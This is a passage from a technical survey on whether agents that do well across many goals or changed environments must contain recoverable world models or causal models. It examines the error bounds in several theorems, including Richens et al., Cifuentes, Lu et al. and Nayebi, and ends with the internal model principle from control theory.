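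Errors do not always accumulate. In the original two-button machine, the lamp's colour after the hundredth press depends only on that press, so a model with an error of 0.01 predicts the colour with the same error. Errors can accumulate when the question concerns a whole sequence, or when one unlikely event changes everything that follows.

### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A vacuous bound does not show that the agent lacks a world model. An agent could know every transition probability exactly but refuse to act on any either-or goal. Its failure rate would be 1, so Theorem 1 would guarantee nothing about it. Theorem 2 has a similar limit, because an agent with only immediate goals could still use a world model to make its choices.

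In Richens and colleagues' own experiments, for example, each agent learned an explicit model of its environment from random experience and planned with it, so it had a world model by construction. Each agent failed completely on some goals, so its failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the recovery method still worked, with an average error of 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000 steps, at a maximum goal depth of 50. Guessing zero for every transition probability would give an average error of 0.05 over all 20 next states, or at least 0.2 over only those that can occur, so the recovered model was more accurate either way.

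When an agent does badly, it may be impossible to tell why from its behaviour alone. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the transitions that fail their test, because the cause could be a wrong model or poor planning. Richens and colleagues likewise accept that their method may underestimate what an agent knows. They suggest that probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read information from a network's internal activity, may find knowledge that doesn't show in the agent's choices.

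## How broad the family of tasks must be

Whether an agent's knowledge shows in its choices depends on the tasks it is given. Richens and colleagues assume the agent is competent at every composite goal up to some depth, and they call such an agent general. But their proof uses only a tiny fraction of these goals. Other theorems concern different tasks, such as maximising a single reward or coping with a changed environment, and imply different things about what the agent must know.

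### Counting goals

Cifuentes estimates how many composite goals there are. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a sub-goal can name any of $2^{|S||A|}$ sets of acceptable combinations of state and action, so there are about $2^{n|S||A|}$ sequences of $n$ sub-goals. Joining any collection of these with "or" gives about $2^{2^{n|S||A|}}$ composite goals of depth $n$. For a machine with two buttons and a two-colour lamp, this is already a number with 1,234 digits at depth 3. (The estimate leaves out the choice of deadline for each sub-goal, which would make the number larger still.)

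The proof requires only the diagnostic goals, about $n/2$ for each transition. There are $|A||S|^2$ transitions, so the total number of goals is of order $n|A||S|^2$. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, and at depth 101 each transition needs 51 goals, for a total of 102,000. If an agent performed well on these goals and failed at all others, we could recover the transition probabilities from it just as accurately as from a general agent.

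| Family (20 states, 5 actions, depth 101) | Approximate number of goals | What an optimal agent's choices reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All composite goals | $2^{2^{10{,}100}}$ | Every $p$, to within 1/50 |
| Composite goals that join only two sequences | $2^{20{,}200}$ | Every $p$, with an error of order $\log n/n$ |
| Diagnostic goals | 102,000 | Every $p$, to within 1/50 |
| Immediate goals | 1 million | No bound on any $p$ |

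The number of goals is evidently a poor guide to how much they reveal. A million immediate goals, one for each set of acceptable next states, reveal less about a transition probability than 51 well-chosen bets.

### Goals with two ways to win

There are few diagnostic goals, but each is very long when written in the formal language of sub-goals. "At most 15 successes in 50 attempts" covers many different orders of success and failure, and the formal goal has to include each order as a separate sequence. With both sides of the bet included, the goal combines $2^{50}$ sequences, or about a million billion.

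Cifuentes's bets between $r$ successes in a row and $s$ failures in a row join only two sequences each, and he proves that competence on goals of this width is enough. There are still a great many such goals, but the number is singly exponential in $n$, and the proof again uses only about $n$ per transition. The best possible chances are $p^r$ and $(1-p)^s$, so an optimal agent goes for the successes as long as

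$$\frac rs\ <\ \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log p}.$$

The right-hand side increases with $p$. The outsider fixes $s$ and raises $r$ until the agent switches its choice, which determines the right-hand side to within $1/s$. For $p=0.3$ and $s=50$, an optimal agent prefers the successes up to $r=14$ and the failures from $r=15$. The right-hand side is then between 0.28 and 0.30, which puts $p$ between 0.292 and 0.302. The right-hand side is less sensitive to $p$ when $p$ is small, which causes the factor of $\log n$ in the error.

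These goals still work well when the agent makes mistakes. Each extra success in the sequence multiplies the chance of winning by $p$, so the bet becomes lopsided within a step or two of the switching point. With $p=0.3$ and $s=50$, an agent with a failure rate of 0.4 can choose freely only at $r=15$. With the original diagnostic goals, the odds near the middle change slowly from one $k$ to the next, and the range in which the agent can choose freely grows as the square root of the number of attempts. With 5,000 attempts, the same agent could choose freely at about 20 values of $k$, but at no more than one value of $r$ under Cifuentes's goals. This narrower range is why the error shrinks faster in Cifuentes's theorem, although his proof for imperfect agents uses goals about three times as deep.

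The disadvantage is that the agent nearly always loses. In the example with 50 failures in a row, the best possible chance of winning near the switching point is about one in 56 million. Nobody could measure the agent's failure rate by watching how often it wins, and an agent that learned from its own successes would probably have none to learn from. With the original diagnostic goals, the better side of the bet always wins at least half the time. So Cifuentes's premise covers far fewer goals, but it may be harder to check.

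### What a single reward reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the opposite extreme, an agent with only one objective. Each state has a fixed reward, and the rewards are not all equal. The agent maximises its total or average reward over time, using a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. An optimal policy of this kind carries exactly $|S|\log_2|A|$ bits of information about the environment, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ is the number of actions. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

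The proof treats the environment as unknown, with every possible table of transition probabilities equally likely at the start. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies. In almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal, because ties require an exact coincidence between the probabilities. Each policy is also optimal in an equal share of the environments. This is because relabelling the actions separately in each state can turn any environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, and relabelling doesn't change how much of the space a set of environments takes up. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the environment down to one of $|A|^{|S|}$ equal parts, which gives $|S|\log_2|A|$ bits of information about it.

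With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to $20\times\log_2 5\approx46$ bits. The environment has $20\times5\times19=1{,}900$ free parameters, since the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. Forty-six bits is enough to rule out all but one part in 95 trillion of the possible environments, but in a space of 1,900 dimensions, shortening the range of every parameter by just 1.7% gives the same reduction. By comparison, the switching point for one transition over 50 attempts can be in any of 51 places, so it can carry up to 5.7 bits, or up to about 10,800 bits for all 1,900 parameters.

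The figure of 46 bits depends on the prior, although Harwood and colleagues show that it holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. In a realistic environment, an outsider might already know that some actions tend to be better than others, and would then learn less. No prior could raise the figure above 46 bits, because there are only $5^{20}$ policies.

Whether several rewards reveal more than one depends on which rewards they are. Suppose the lamp machine gives a reward whenever the lamp is green. Let $g$ be the chance that the lamp is green after the next press if it is green now, and $h$ the chance if it is red now. In the long run the lamp is green for a fraction $h/(1-g+h)$ of the time. This fraction increases with both $g$ and $h$, so in each state an optimal agent presses whichever button is more likely to make the lamp green, which reveals two bits,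 one for each colour. If the machine rewards red instead, the agent presses the other button in each state, and an outsider learns nothing new. Every non-constant reward on two colours favours either green or red, so even the optimal policies for all of these rewards together carry only two bits.

The fault from the earlier example never changes which button is better for which colour, so an outsider can't detect it from the choices of an agent that maximises reward on this machine. This agent plans over an unlimited future, so a long horizon is not enough. The goals must also make the agent compare A working with A failing, as the diagnostic goals do.

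Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies to future work, asking whether one could bound the information in a policy whose performance is within $\delta$ of the best. A rough calculation suggests that the bound could be zero at quite modest values of $\delta$. Suppose that ten of the 20 states give a reward of 1 and the other ten give none. If all environments are equally likely, a typical action leads to a rewarded state about 50% of the time, while the best of the five actions does so about 63% of the time. An agent that always takes the first action falls short of the optimum by about 20% on average, yet its policy contains no information about the environment because it is the same in every one.

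### Models of only some actions

A robot that can pick up blocks does not obviously need to know what would happen if it closed its gripper on empty air. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) try to capture this with a theorem about partial world models, which cover only some combinations of state and action. The actions are abstract, such as "pick up the red block", and each has an intent, which describes what should happen. A state affords an action if taking that action there has roughly the intended result. For example, a state affords picking up a block when nothing is on top of the block.

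Their theorem also relaxes the requirement that the agent do well on every goal. The agent's chance of achieving a task may fall short of the best possible chance by up to $\zeta$ (an absolute difference, unlike the failure rate), and on each task there is a chance of at most $\eta$ that it falls short by more. If the agent is deterministic and $\eta<1/2$, its policy determines an estimate of each transition probability for the afforded actions, with

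$$P\bigl(|\hat p-p|\ge\phi+\epsilon\bigr)\ \le\ \frac{\rho^{\,m\epsilon}}{1-\rho},\qquad \phi=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{m(1-\zeta)}},\qquad \rho=2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$$

for any $\epsilon>0$. (Khetarpal and colleagues write $\delta$ for $\eta$.) Here $m$ is the number of attempts. The statement of the theorem treats it as the goal depth, but in the proof a task with $m$ attempts has depth $2m+1$.

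The term $\phi$ plays the same role as the bound in Richens and colleagues' theorem, and the rest allows for tasks on which the agent does badly. For 500 attempts with $\zeta=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, $\phi$ is 0.027, and the chance of an error of 0.047 or more is at most 1.5%. The proof as written establishes this limit separately for overestimates and underestimates, so the limit for an error in either direction should probably be 3%.

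But the proof assumes, doubtfully, that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. Suppose $p$ is 0.3 but the agent chooses as if it were 0.5. Over 500 attempts, it makes bad bets for every $k$ from 153 to 249 and good ones for every other $k$. It exceeds the allowed shortfall of 0.2 on only 19% of the diagnostic goals. With $\eta=0.19$, the formula gives a probability below one in ten million for an error of 0.2, yet this agent's choices give an estimate of 0.5. The formula fails because independence implies that mistakes are scattered at random, whereas a wrong world model would cause mistakes at consecutive values of $k$, as it does here.

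Khetarpal and colleagues say the result is about agents that achieve "task-agnostic, language-conditioned intents". This is somewhat misleading, because language plays no part in the proof. The proof uses the same bets on the number of successes as before, restricted to afforded actions. A robot that only picks up whichever block someone asks for would not be enough, because it would make the same attempt however often it failed, and so may not know the failure rate.

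The paper's experiment tests how useful partial models are. In a simulated tabletop environment, a robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together. A large language model predicted the results of actions, and a search procedure used its predictions to choose what to do. The unrestricted search considered all actions. For the restricted search, the language model first listed the afforded actions, using a few rules such as not moving a block with another on top of it. With three blocks, the restricted search found a rewarding state after 2.75 simulated attempts on average and finished the task in about five steps. The unrestricted search found none in its four permitted attempts and never finished within ten steps. With five blocks, the restricted search earned about twice as much reward when the robot carried out its choices (1.56 against 0.79). These averages, over only four runs, support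 the claim that leaving out irrelevant actions reduces the search needed. The experiment does not test the theorem, because it did not involve recovering a world model from an agent's choices.

### When the environment changes

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the goal fixed and vary the environment. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of these changes must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and how likely each variable's values are given its direct causes. One can use it to calculate what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value.

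The changes they consider are local interventions, which set or relabel the value of a variable without regard to any other variable, and random mixtures of these. Curing a disease in every patient is a local intervention. Curing it in a random half of them is a mixture. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's decision affects its score directly, but not the variables in the environment that also affect the score;
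- no single policy is best for every distribution of those variables;
- the agent knows which change has happened, but has no chance to retrain;
- its regret is at most $\delta$ after every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it can't observe.

Regret is the absolute loss in expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first assumption covers tasks like diagnosis and image classification but excludes controlled Markov processes, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. An outsider who knows the variables and the scoring rule can then work out the causal model from the agent's policies. The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are those where effects happen to cancel exactly.

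In a simple version of one of their medical examples, a doctor decides whether to give a drug to patients who may have two hidden conditions, X and Y. She scores 1 for treating a patient who has Y or not treating one who doesn't, and 0 otherwise, so she should treat whenever the chance of Y is above 1/2. X causes Y, which occurs in 80% of people with X and 20% of people without it.

An outsider can recover the 80% figure by telling the doctor about a population in which a random fraction $w$ of patients were given X and the rest were cured of Y. The chance that a patient has Y is then $0.8w$. An optimal doctor starts treating at $w=0.625$, where this chance reaches 1/2, so the outsider calculates that the chance of Y among patients given X is $0.5/0.625=0.8$. The outsider then repeats this with patients cured of X instead of given X, and finds that their chance of Y is 0.2. Because the two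 answers differ, X must influence Y.

A doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 could start treating at any $w$ from 0.594 to 0.656, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. With a regret of up to 0.1, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that someone with a slightly inaccurate causal model can find policies whose regret is proportional to the inaccuracy.

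An outsider studying an imperfect agent may also miss weak causal links. If Y occurred in 75% of people without X, the outsider would estimate a range of about 71% to 79% at a regret of 0.05. This overlaps with the range of 76% to 84% for people with X, so the outsider could not tell whether X affects Y and would leave the link out. The links this method misses have effects of about the same size as the regret, and it never adds a link that doesn't exist. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, it found the correct causal structure about 90% of the time, even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions.

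### Why new goals demand less

Richens and Everitt point out that an agent that can handle every change of environment must also know enough to handle any new goal in the same environment, because it can use its causal model to find the best policy for any scoring rule. The reverse is not true for the tasks they consider. In an unchanged population, the doctor's best decision under any scoring rule depends only on how often the conditions occur together, not on whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

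For example, suppose that 75% of patients have X, and that Y is again present in 80% of those with X and 20% of those without. Overall, 65% of patients have Y. A doctor who knew only these frequencies could get the best possible score under every scoring rule. But if someone then cured X in every patient, she would need to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If X causes Y, the proportion with Y falls to 20% and she should stop treating. If Y causes X, it stays at 65% and she should continue.

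This contrast is weaker for an agent that acts on its environment, because its actions are interventions. To do well on the diagnostic goals, the agent needs information about what pressing A would do. But a transition probability combines the effects of everything that influences the result. If A fails 70% of the time, partly because of a worn spring and partly because of damp, an agent can bet perfectly on how often A will work without knowing about either cause. It would have to separate their effects to predict how often A would work with a new spring, but it needs to make that prediction only if the family of tasks includes machines with new springs.

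The stronger conclusion requires the agent to do well after every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. This would be very hard to check, because nobody could list all the relevant variables in a real environment. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

### Environments that call for the same choices

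All of these theorems are subject to the same limit. Suppose a transition has probability $p$ in one environment and $p'$ in another, and some policy meets the theorem's premise in both. Any method that estimates the probability from the policy alone must return the same estimate for both environments, so its error is at least $|p-p'|/2$ in at least one of them. Competence requires an agent to distinguish two environments only if they require different choices on at least one of the tasks.

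On the faulty lamp machine, A's chance of turning the lamp green could be either 0.106 or 0.898, so any estimate based on reward-maximising policies can be wrong by 0.396 or more. The doctor who knows only frequencies likewise cannot determine the direction of causation, no matter how many scoring rules she has mastered.

Allowing mistakes makes the problem worse, because a policy that is optimal in one environment may then be acceptable in others. In the earlier case of 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, a switch at 14 successes was compatible with any $p$ from about 0.26 to 0.30, so no formula can estimate $p$ with a worst-case error below about 0.02.

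This suggests a way to check any claim that a broad range of abilities proves that an agent has a world model. One can look for two environments that differ in the respect that matters and a single policy that would do well enough in both. If such a policy exists, adding even thousands of tasks won't help tell the environments apart unless the policy fails at one of them in at least one environment, and a single such task may be enough.

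## How much error the theorems can tolerate

How well an agent must perform depends on how a theorem combines the agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues count only the worst one, so a single goal that the agent always fails makes $\delta=1$ and the bound in Theorem 1 infinite.

The proof estimates each transition probability only from its own diagnostic goals, so an agent that fails every goal about one transition may still reveal all the other probabilities accurately. But within the goals for a single transition, one mistake can badly distort the estimate. With $p=0.3$ and 50 attempts, an optimal agent opens with B for $k$ from 0 to 14 and with A from 15 onwards. Suppose that the agent also opens with A at $k=1$, which is a bet on at most one success in 50 attempts and almost certain to lose. The recovery method uses the smallest $k$ at which the agent opens with A, so it returns an estimate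 of 0.02 instead of 0.30, even though 50 of the 51 openings were right.

### An experiment with agents that break the premise

The agents in Richens and colleagues' 20-state environment, which all had $\delta=1$, show how well recovery can work without the premise. There were ten agents for each of eleven amounts of training, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The recovery method asked each agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, much like the two-sequence goals that Cifuentes later analysed. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

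| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

They also calculated the greatest depth $n$ at which each agent's average regret was at most 0.04. The average error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as the bound in Theorem 1. This $n$ measures how far an agent's competence extends, not how deep the questions were. For any one agent, deeper questions soon stopped reducing the error, as the table shows.

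The remaining error seems to have come from the agents' own models, which they learned by counting outcomes. An agent trained on 10,000 steps, spread over 100 combinations of state and action, tried each combination about 100 times. For an outcome with a probability of 0.2, the frequency in 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average. Agents trained on 500 steps tried each combination about five times, which raises the average error to about 0.13. These figures are close to the errors at depth 200, so the method probably recovered the agents' models almost exactly, including their mistakes.

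Another result in the paper by Richens and colleagues explains this. If we measure an agent's failure rate by what its own model predicts rather than by what really happens, Theorem 1 still holds, but the method recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. The agents in the experiment planned optimally with their models, so by this measure their failure rate was about zero, however badly they did in reality. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recovery tolerates an inaccurate model, but much weaker evidence about agents that plan badly or whose choices don't fit any single model.

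### How small slips compound

The earlier agent that always bet correctly but sometimes got stuck had a worse bound at 500 attempts than at 50. To find the best depth for such an agent, suppose it completes each sub-goal with probability $r$, its slips are independent and final, and the best possible agent never slips. Then $1-\delta$ is about $r^n$, and the bound in Theorem 1 becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)\,r^n}}.$$

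Extra depth increases $n-1$ but reduces $r^n$, so there is a best depth, which is near $1/(1-r)$. At that depth the agent falls short of the best possible performance by roughly 63%. For $p=0.5$, the formula gives:

| Reliability per sub-goal ($r$) | Best depth | Smallest bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 | 0.04 |
| 0.9999 | 10,001 | 0.012 |

The smallest bound is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r}$, so if the agent slips a tenth as often, the bound becomes only about three times smaller. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the agent could slip only once in about 14,000 sub-goals. For a rare transition with probability $p$, the bound is smaller than the error from guessing zero only if the slip rate is less than about a fifth of $p$. With $p=0.01$, that is fewer than one slip in 540 sub-goals.

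The diagnostic goals have no deadline, so a wrong action usually only delays the agent. Only errors that permanently prevent success, such as stopping early or looping forever, should count towards $r$.

An outsider who can measure $r$ separately can also correct for it. If slips are equally likely on both sides of a bet, the agent's chance of success is $r^n$ times the best chance on the side it chose. Dividing $1-\delta$ by $r^n therefore removes the effect of slips, and the remaining shortfall comes from bad bets. For example, if an agent has $r=0.99$ and a measured failure rate of 0.70 at depth 101, then $0.99^{101}\approx0.36$ and the corrected failure rate is $1-0.30/0.36\approx0.17$. The bound for $p=0.5$ falls from 0.13 to 0.08.

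### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues use a similar compounding argument to show that a uniform failure rate is unrealistic. Their Proposition 3.1 starts with an agent that falls short of the best possible performance on some goal by a fraction $\gamma$. They build a longer goal that requires the agent to achieve the first one $N$ times, returning to the starting state in between. The agent's performance relative to the best possible falls to $(1-\gamma)^N$ or less, which approaches zero as $N$ grows. A shortfall of 1% becomes a failure rate above 0.5 after 69 repetitions and above 0.9 after 230.

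The proposition covers only deterministic agents without memory, whose failure rate is already 1 at depth 2. They always press the same button on red, so they can't achieve "press A on red, then later press B on red". The repetition argument also assumes that the agent acts on the longer goal as it did on the original, but an agent that takes its goal into account may act differently. If an agent with memory is optimal on every goal except one, where it falls short by 10%, its failure rate is 0.1 at every depth. So the proposition doesn't rule out a uniform failure rate for agents with memory, although any error that such an agent keeps repeating will compound.

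Lu and colleagues propose certifying transitions one at a time instead, using their choice between exactly $r$ successes in $m$ attempts and exactly $r+1$ (where $r$ is now a number of successes). The second result is more likely than the first by a factor of

$$\frac{m-r}{r+1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An agent with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ can choose the less likely result only if this factor is close enough to 1. Choosing $r$ therefore puts an upper limit on $p$, and choosing $r+1$ puts a lower limit on it. For example, suppose that with $m=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the agent prefers the larger number up to $r=29$ and the smaller from $r=30$. Then $p$ is between 0.276 and 0.330, and the method estimates it as $30.5/101\approx0.302$. The transition passes if the true $p$ lies between the limits.

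Theorem 3.2 states that, for any transition that passes with $\delta<1/2$,

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

Because the second term doesn't shrink with depth, this bound is tighter than the one in Theorem 1 only up to a point. For $p=0.5$, that point is about 38,000 attempts with $\delta=0.01$ and about 75 with $\delta=0.15$. For a rare transition and $\delta$ above about 1/3, the bound is never smaller than the error from guessing zero. Some of this weakness comes from a loose proof. With $\delta=0.4$ and $p=0.5$, the second term is 0.5, which makes the bound vacuous, but the limits the method calculates from a long series of bets would allow an error of only about 0.125.

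A bigger limitation is that the test requires the true value of $p$. Anyone who has that value can find the error by subtracting it from the estimate, without a theorem. Lu and colleagues accept that the test needs outside information, perhaps from a simulator or logged data, and present it as a way to audit what an agent knows about an environment the auditor already understands. That use seems reasonable, but the test covers only the agent's opening choices, so an agent that opens correctly and then does nothing would pass on every transition while failing every goal.

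They justify the outside check with Theorem 3.3, which concerns an agent that falls short by more than $\gamma$ on every goal in some set. An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent is competent, with a failure rate of at most $\delta<\gamma$, must infer a model that differs from reality, but the guaranteed difference is small. With $\gamma=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$, depth 100 and goals that the best agent always achieves, the theorem guarantees only that the model is wrong about some action's outcomes by a total variation distance of more than 0.002.

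In the main experiment, ten agents each learned a model of a 20-state, 5-action environment from 4,000 random steps and planned with it. Lu and colleagues tested transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Sampling error alone seems to explain how many passed. Each agent tried each combination of state and action about 40 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.063. We can then calculate how often the estimate would be close enough to pass by chance:

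| $\delta$ | Attempts | Reported pass rate | Rate expected from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 26.0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.3% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 3.2% | 4% |
| 0.15 | 25 | 53.5% | 53% |
| 0.15 | 100 | 40.2% | 38% |
| 0.15 | 400 | 35.0% | 33% |

The match is surprisingly good, given that the calculation assumes every transition has $p=0.2$ and every combination is equally well explored. The match suggests that the test mostly selected transitions that an agent happened to estimate accurately, rather than parts of the environment that the agent had mastered.

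In a second experiment, an agent learned a maze of 625 squares from 30,000 random steps. Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had not. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but on the way to the pen and paper it walked into walls and got stuck in loops. So the test can find places where a poor model leads to poor behaviour, at least for an agent known to plan with its model.

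In a third environment, based on Atari games, the paper reports an average error of 0.053 with $\delta=0.01$ and 100 attempts, although Theorem 3.2 allows at most 0.008 for any transition that passes. Perhaps the average includes transitions that failed the test.

### Agents that choose at random

A deterministic agent has to commit to one side of each bet, whereas an agent that randomises can divide its chances between them. If one side wins with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, Cifuentes shows that a randomising agent must open with that side more than half the time only when

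$$\varepsilon\ >\ \frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta=0.2$, a randomising agent has to favour the better side only when that side's chance is above 62.5%, compared with 56% for a deterministic agent. With $\delta=0.4$, the thresholds are 83% and 62.5%. At $\delta=0.5$, the threshold for a randomising agent reaches 100%, which is why the agent that opened at random could meet the premise.

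For $\delta$ below 1/2 and $m$ attempts, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac1m,\qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

As $\delta$ approaches 1/2, $L$ grows without limit, but only slowly. For $p=0.3$ and 50 attempts, the bound rises from the earlier 0.12 at $\delta=0.2$ to 0.17 at $\delta=0.4$ and 0.25 at $\delta=0.49$. That last bound is larger than the error from simply guessing 0.5, which is 0.2.

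Slips are a bigger problem here because they count towards the failure rate and can easily push it above 1/2. With 99% reliability per sub-goal, the failure rate passes 1/2 at a depth of 69, and the smallest bound for $p=0.5$ is about 0.28, compared with 0.12 for a deterministic agent. At 99.9% reliability, the smallest bound is about 0.07 instead of 0.04, and at 90% the bound is vacuous at every depth.

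### Average regret

Nayebi's Theorem 1 also covers randomising agents, but assumes a limit only on their average regret $\bar\delta$, over all transitions and all values of $k$. To estimate $p$, the outsider adds up the agent's probabilities of opening with B over all $k$, subtracts 1/2 and divides by the number of attempts. This makes isolated mistakes much less harmful. For the agent with one wrong opening at $k=1$, the mistake lowers the estimate from 0.29 to 0.27.

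The proof separates clear-cut bets from close ones. A bet is clear-cut if the better side's chance of winning is at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$, where one can choose any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2. This choice determines the two constants in the bound:

$$c=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}.$$

The constant $c$ is the smallest regret that a wrong choice on a clear-cut bet can cause. An agent with average regret $\bar\delta$ can therefore put an average probability of at most $\bar\delta/c$ on the wrong side of such bets. On close bets the agent might do anything, but by Chebyshev's inequality these all have $k$ within $t$ standard deviations of the mean number of successes. With $n$ now standing for the number of attempts, as in Nayebi's paper, the average error is at most

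$$2t\times\text{average of }\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\ +\ \frac{\bar\delta}{c}\ +\ O\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

Since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is at most 1/2, this implies the simpler bound given earlier, with a first term of $t/\sqrt n$.

Because $c$ is always below 1, the regret term alone is larger than $\bar\delta$. Guessing zero has an average error of $1/|S|$ in a world of $|S|$ states, so the bound can beat it only if the average regret is below $1/|S|$, or 5% with 20 states. An agent close to this limit also needs great depth. If every action has five equally likely outcomes and we ignore the $O(1/n)$ term, the bound requires about 90 attempts at an average regret of 1% and about 12,000 at 4%.

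No amount of extra depth removes the regret term. Suppose an agent bets as if $p$ were 0.5 when it is really 0.3. It chooses the wrong side whenever $k$ is between about 30% and 50% of the number of attempts, which is about a fifth of all the bets, however many attempts there are. Greater depth makes these bets more lopsided, so the regret on each one approaches 1 and the average over all bets approaches 0.2, which is the error in the agent's belief. For an agent that always bets according to a fixed belief, average regret at great depth equals average error, so assuming that average regret is at most 5% can't guarantee that average error is below 5%.

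An agent can have an average regret below 5% without knowing anything about its environment. If an agent always bets on "at most $k$ successes", the outsider would recover a probability of zero for every transition. In the 20-state world with five equally likely outcomes per action, this agent's average regret is about 4.4% on goals of 100 attempts and approaches 5% as the goals get longer. In a world of 50,000 states it would be at most about 0.002%, because nearly all the transitions are impossible or very rare, and the agent is almost always right about those. Averaging only over transitions that can happen would raise its regret in the 20-state world to nearly 20%, a much fairer measure of its ignorance, but the tester would first have to know which transitions are possible.

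## What approximate success forces in control theory

The internal model principle, an older necessity theorem from control theory, concerns what a controller must contain, not just what its choices reveal. The original theorem is exact, but for simple systems a few lines of algebra show how much of it still holds when the controller makes small errors.

The principle concerns output regulation, the problem of keeping some quantity on target despite outside disturbances. The plant is the system being controlled, such as a car, and the controller measures the plant and acts on it. The disturbances come from an exosystem, a process that neither the plant nor the controller can influence. In their review *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021) count regulation as successful if all variables in the plant and controller stay bounded and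 the error (the gap between the quantity and its target) goes to zero for every disturbance the exosystem can produce. Regulation is robust if the same controller still succeeds after small changes to the plant, with the exosystem unchanged.

*The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) considers linear systems, whose response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the responses to each. The pair's earlier paper, *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), concludes that robust regulation requires feedback of the error and "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" (quoted by Bin, Huang and colleagues). "Reduplicated" means that a controller that regulates several quantities needs a copy of the model for each.

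### Why exact regulation forces a copy

Suppose a car on cruise control reaches a long hill that would slow it by $d=10$ km/h. The controller opens the throttle enough to add $u$ km/h, so if we ignore inertia, the car is $e=d-u$ km/h below its target speed. The slope is constant, but the controller is not given its steepness.

A controller with a slope sensor could set $u=10$ directly. But if the engine is worn and delivers only 80% of the expected effect, the error stays at $d-0.8u=2$ km/h. The right throttle setting depends on the engine as well as the slope, and only the error shows whether the setting is right, so robustness requires feedback.

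When the error is zero, the feedback signal is also zero, however steep the hill. The controller must still hold the throttle at 10, or at 12.5 with the worn engine. It must therefore be able to produce any constant signal without an error to drive it, as the exosystem does.

An integrator has this ability because it changes the throttle at a rate proportional to the error, $\dot u=Ke$, so the throttle stays wherever it is when the error reaches zero. The error decays as $d\exp(-Kt)$ with the good engine and $d\exp(-0.8Kt)$ with the worn one, so wear slows the correction but leaves no permanent error. A linear controller without an integrator can't hold a nonzero throttle at zero error, because in steady state its throttle is a finite multiple of the error.

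On evenly spaced rolling hills, the disturbance is a sinusoid with some frequency $\omega$. A linear controller responds to an error at $\omega$ by moving the throttle at the same frequency, and the ratio of the throttle's amplitude to the error's is its gain at $\omega$. If this gain is finite, zero error again means zero correction. The controller therefore needs an undamped resonance, an internal oscillator that keeps oscillating at $\omega$ when nothing drives it. Any remaining error at $\omega$ would make the oscillation keep growing, so it can become steady only when that error is gone.

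The oscillator's frequency has to be exactly right. Suppose it follows

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-\omega_0^2x_1+\omega_0e,\qquad u=x_2.$$

Its gain at $\omega$ is $\omega_0\omega/|\omega_0^2-\omega^2|$. If the frequency of the hills is 1% above $\omega_0$, the gain is about 50 and about 2% of the disturbance remains. If it is 10% above, the gain is about 5 and 19% remains.

In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) suggest that integral control has been so successful in industry because an integrator has no frequency to tune, while more complex internal models require unrealistic calibration. Engineers can let a controller adjust its own parameters as it runs, but Sepulchre and colleagues argue that this makes it less robust.

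A controller that has to follow a moving target needs an internal model even when there are no disturbances. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves this for systems with multiple inputs and outputs, using only target signals.

### An amplifier with no model

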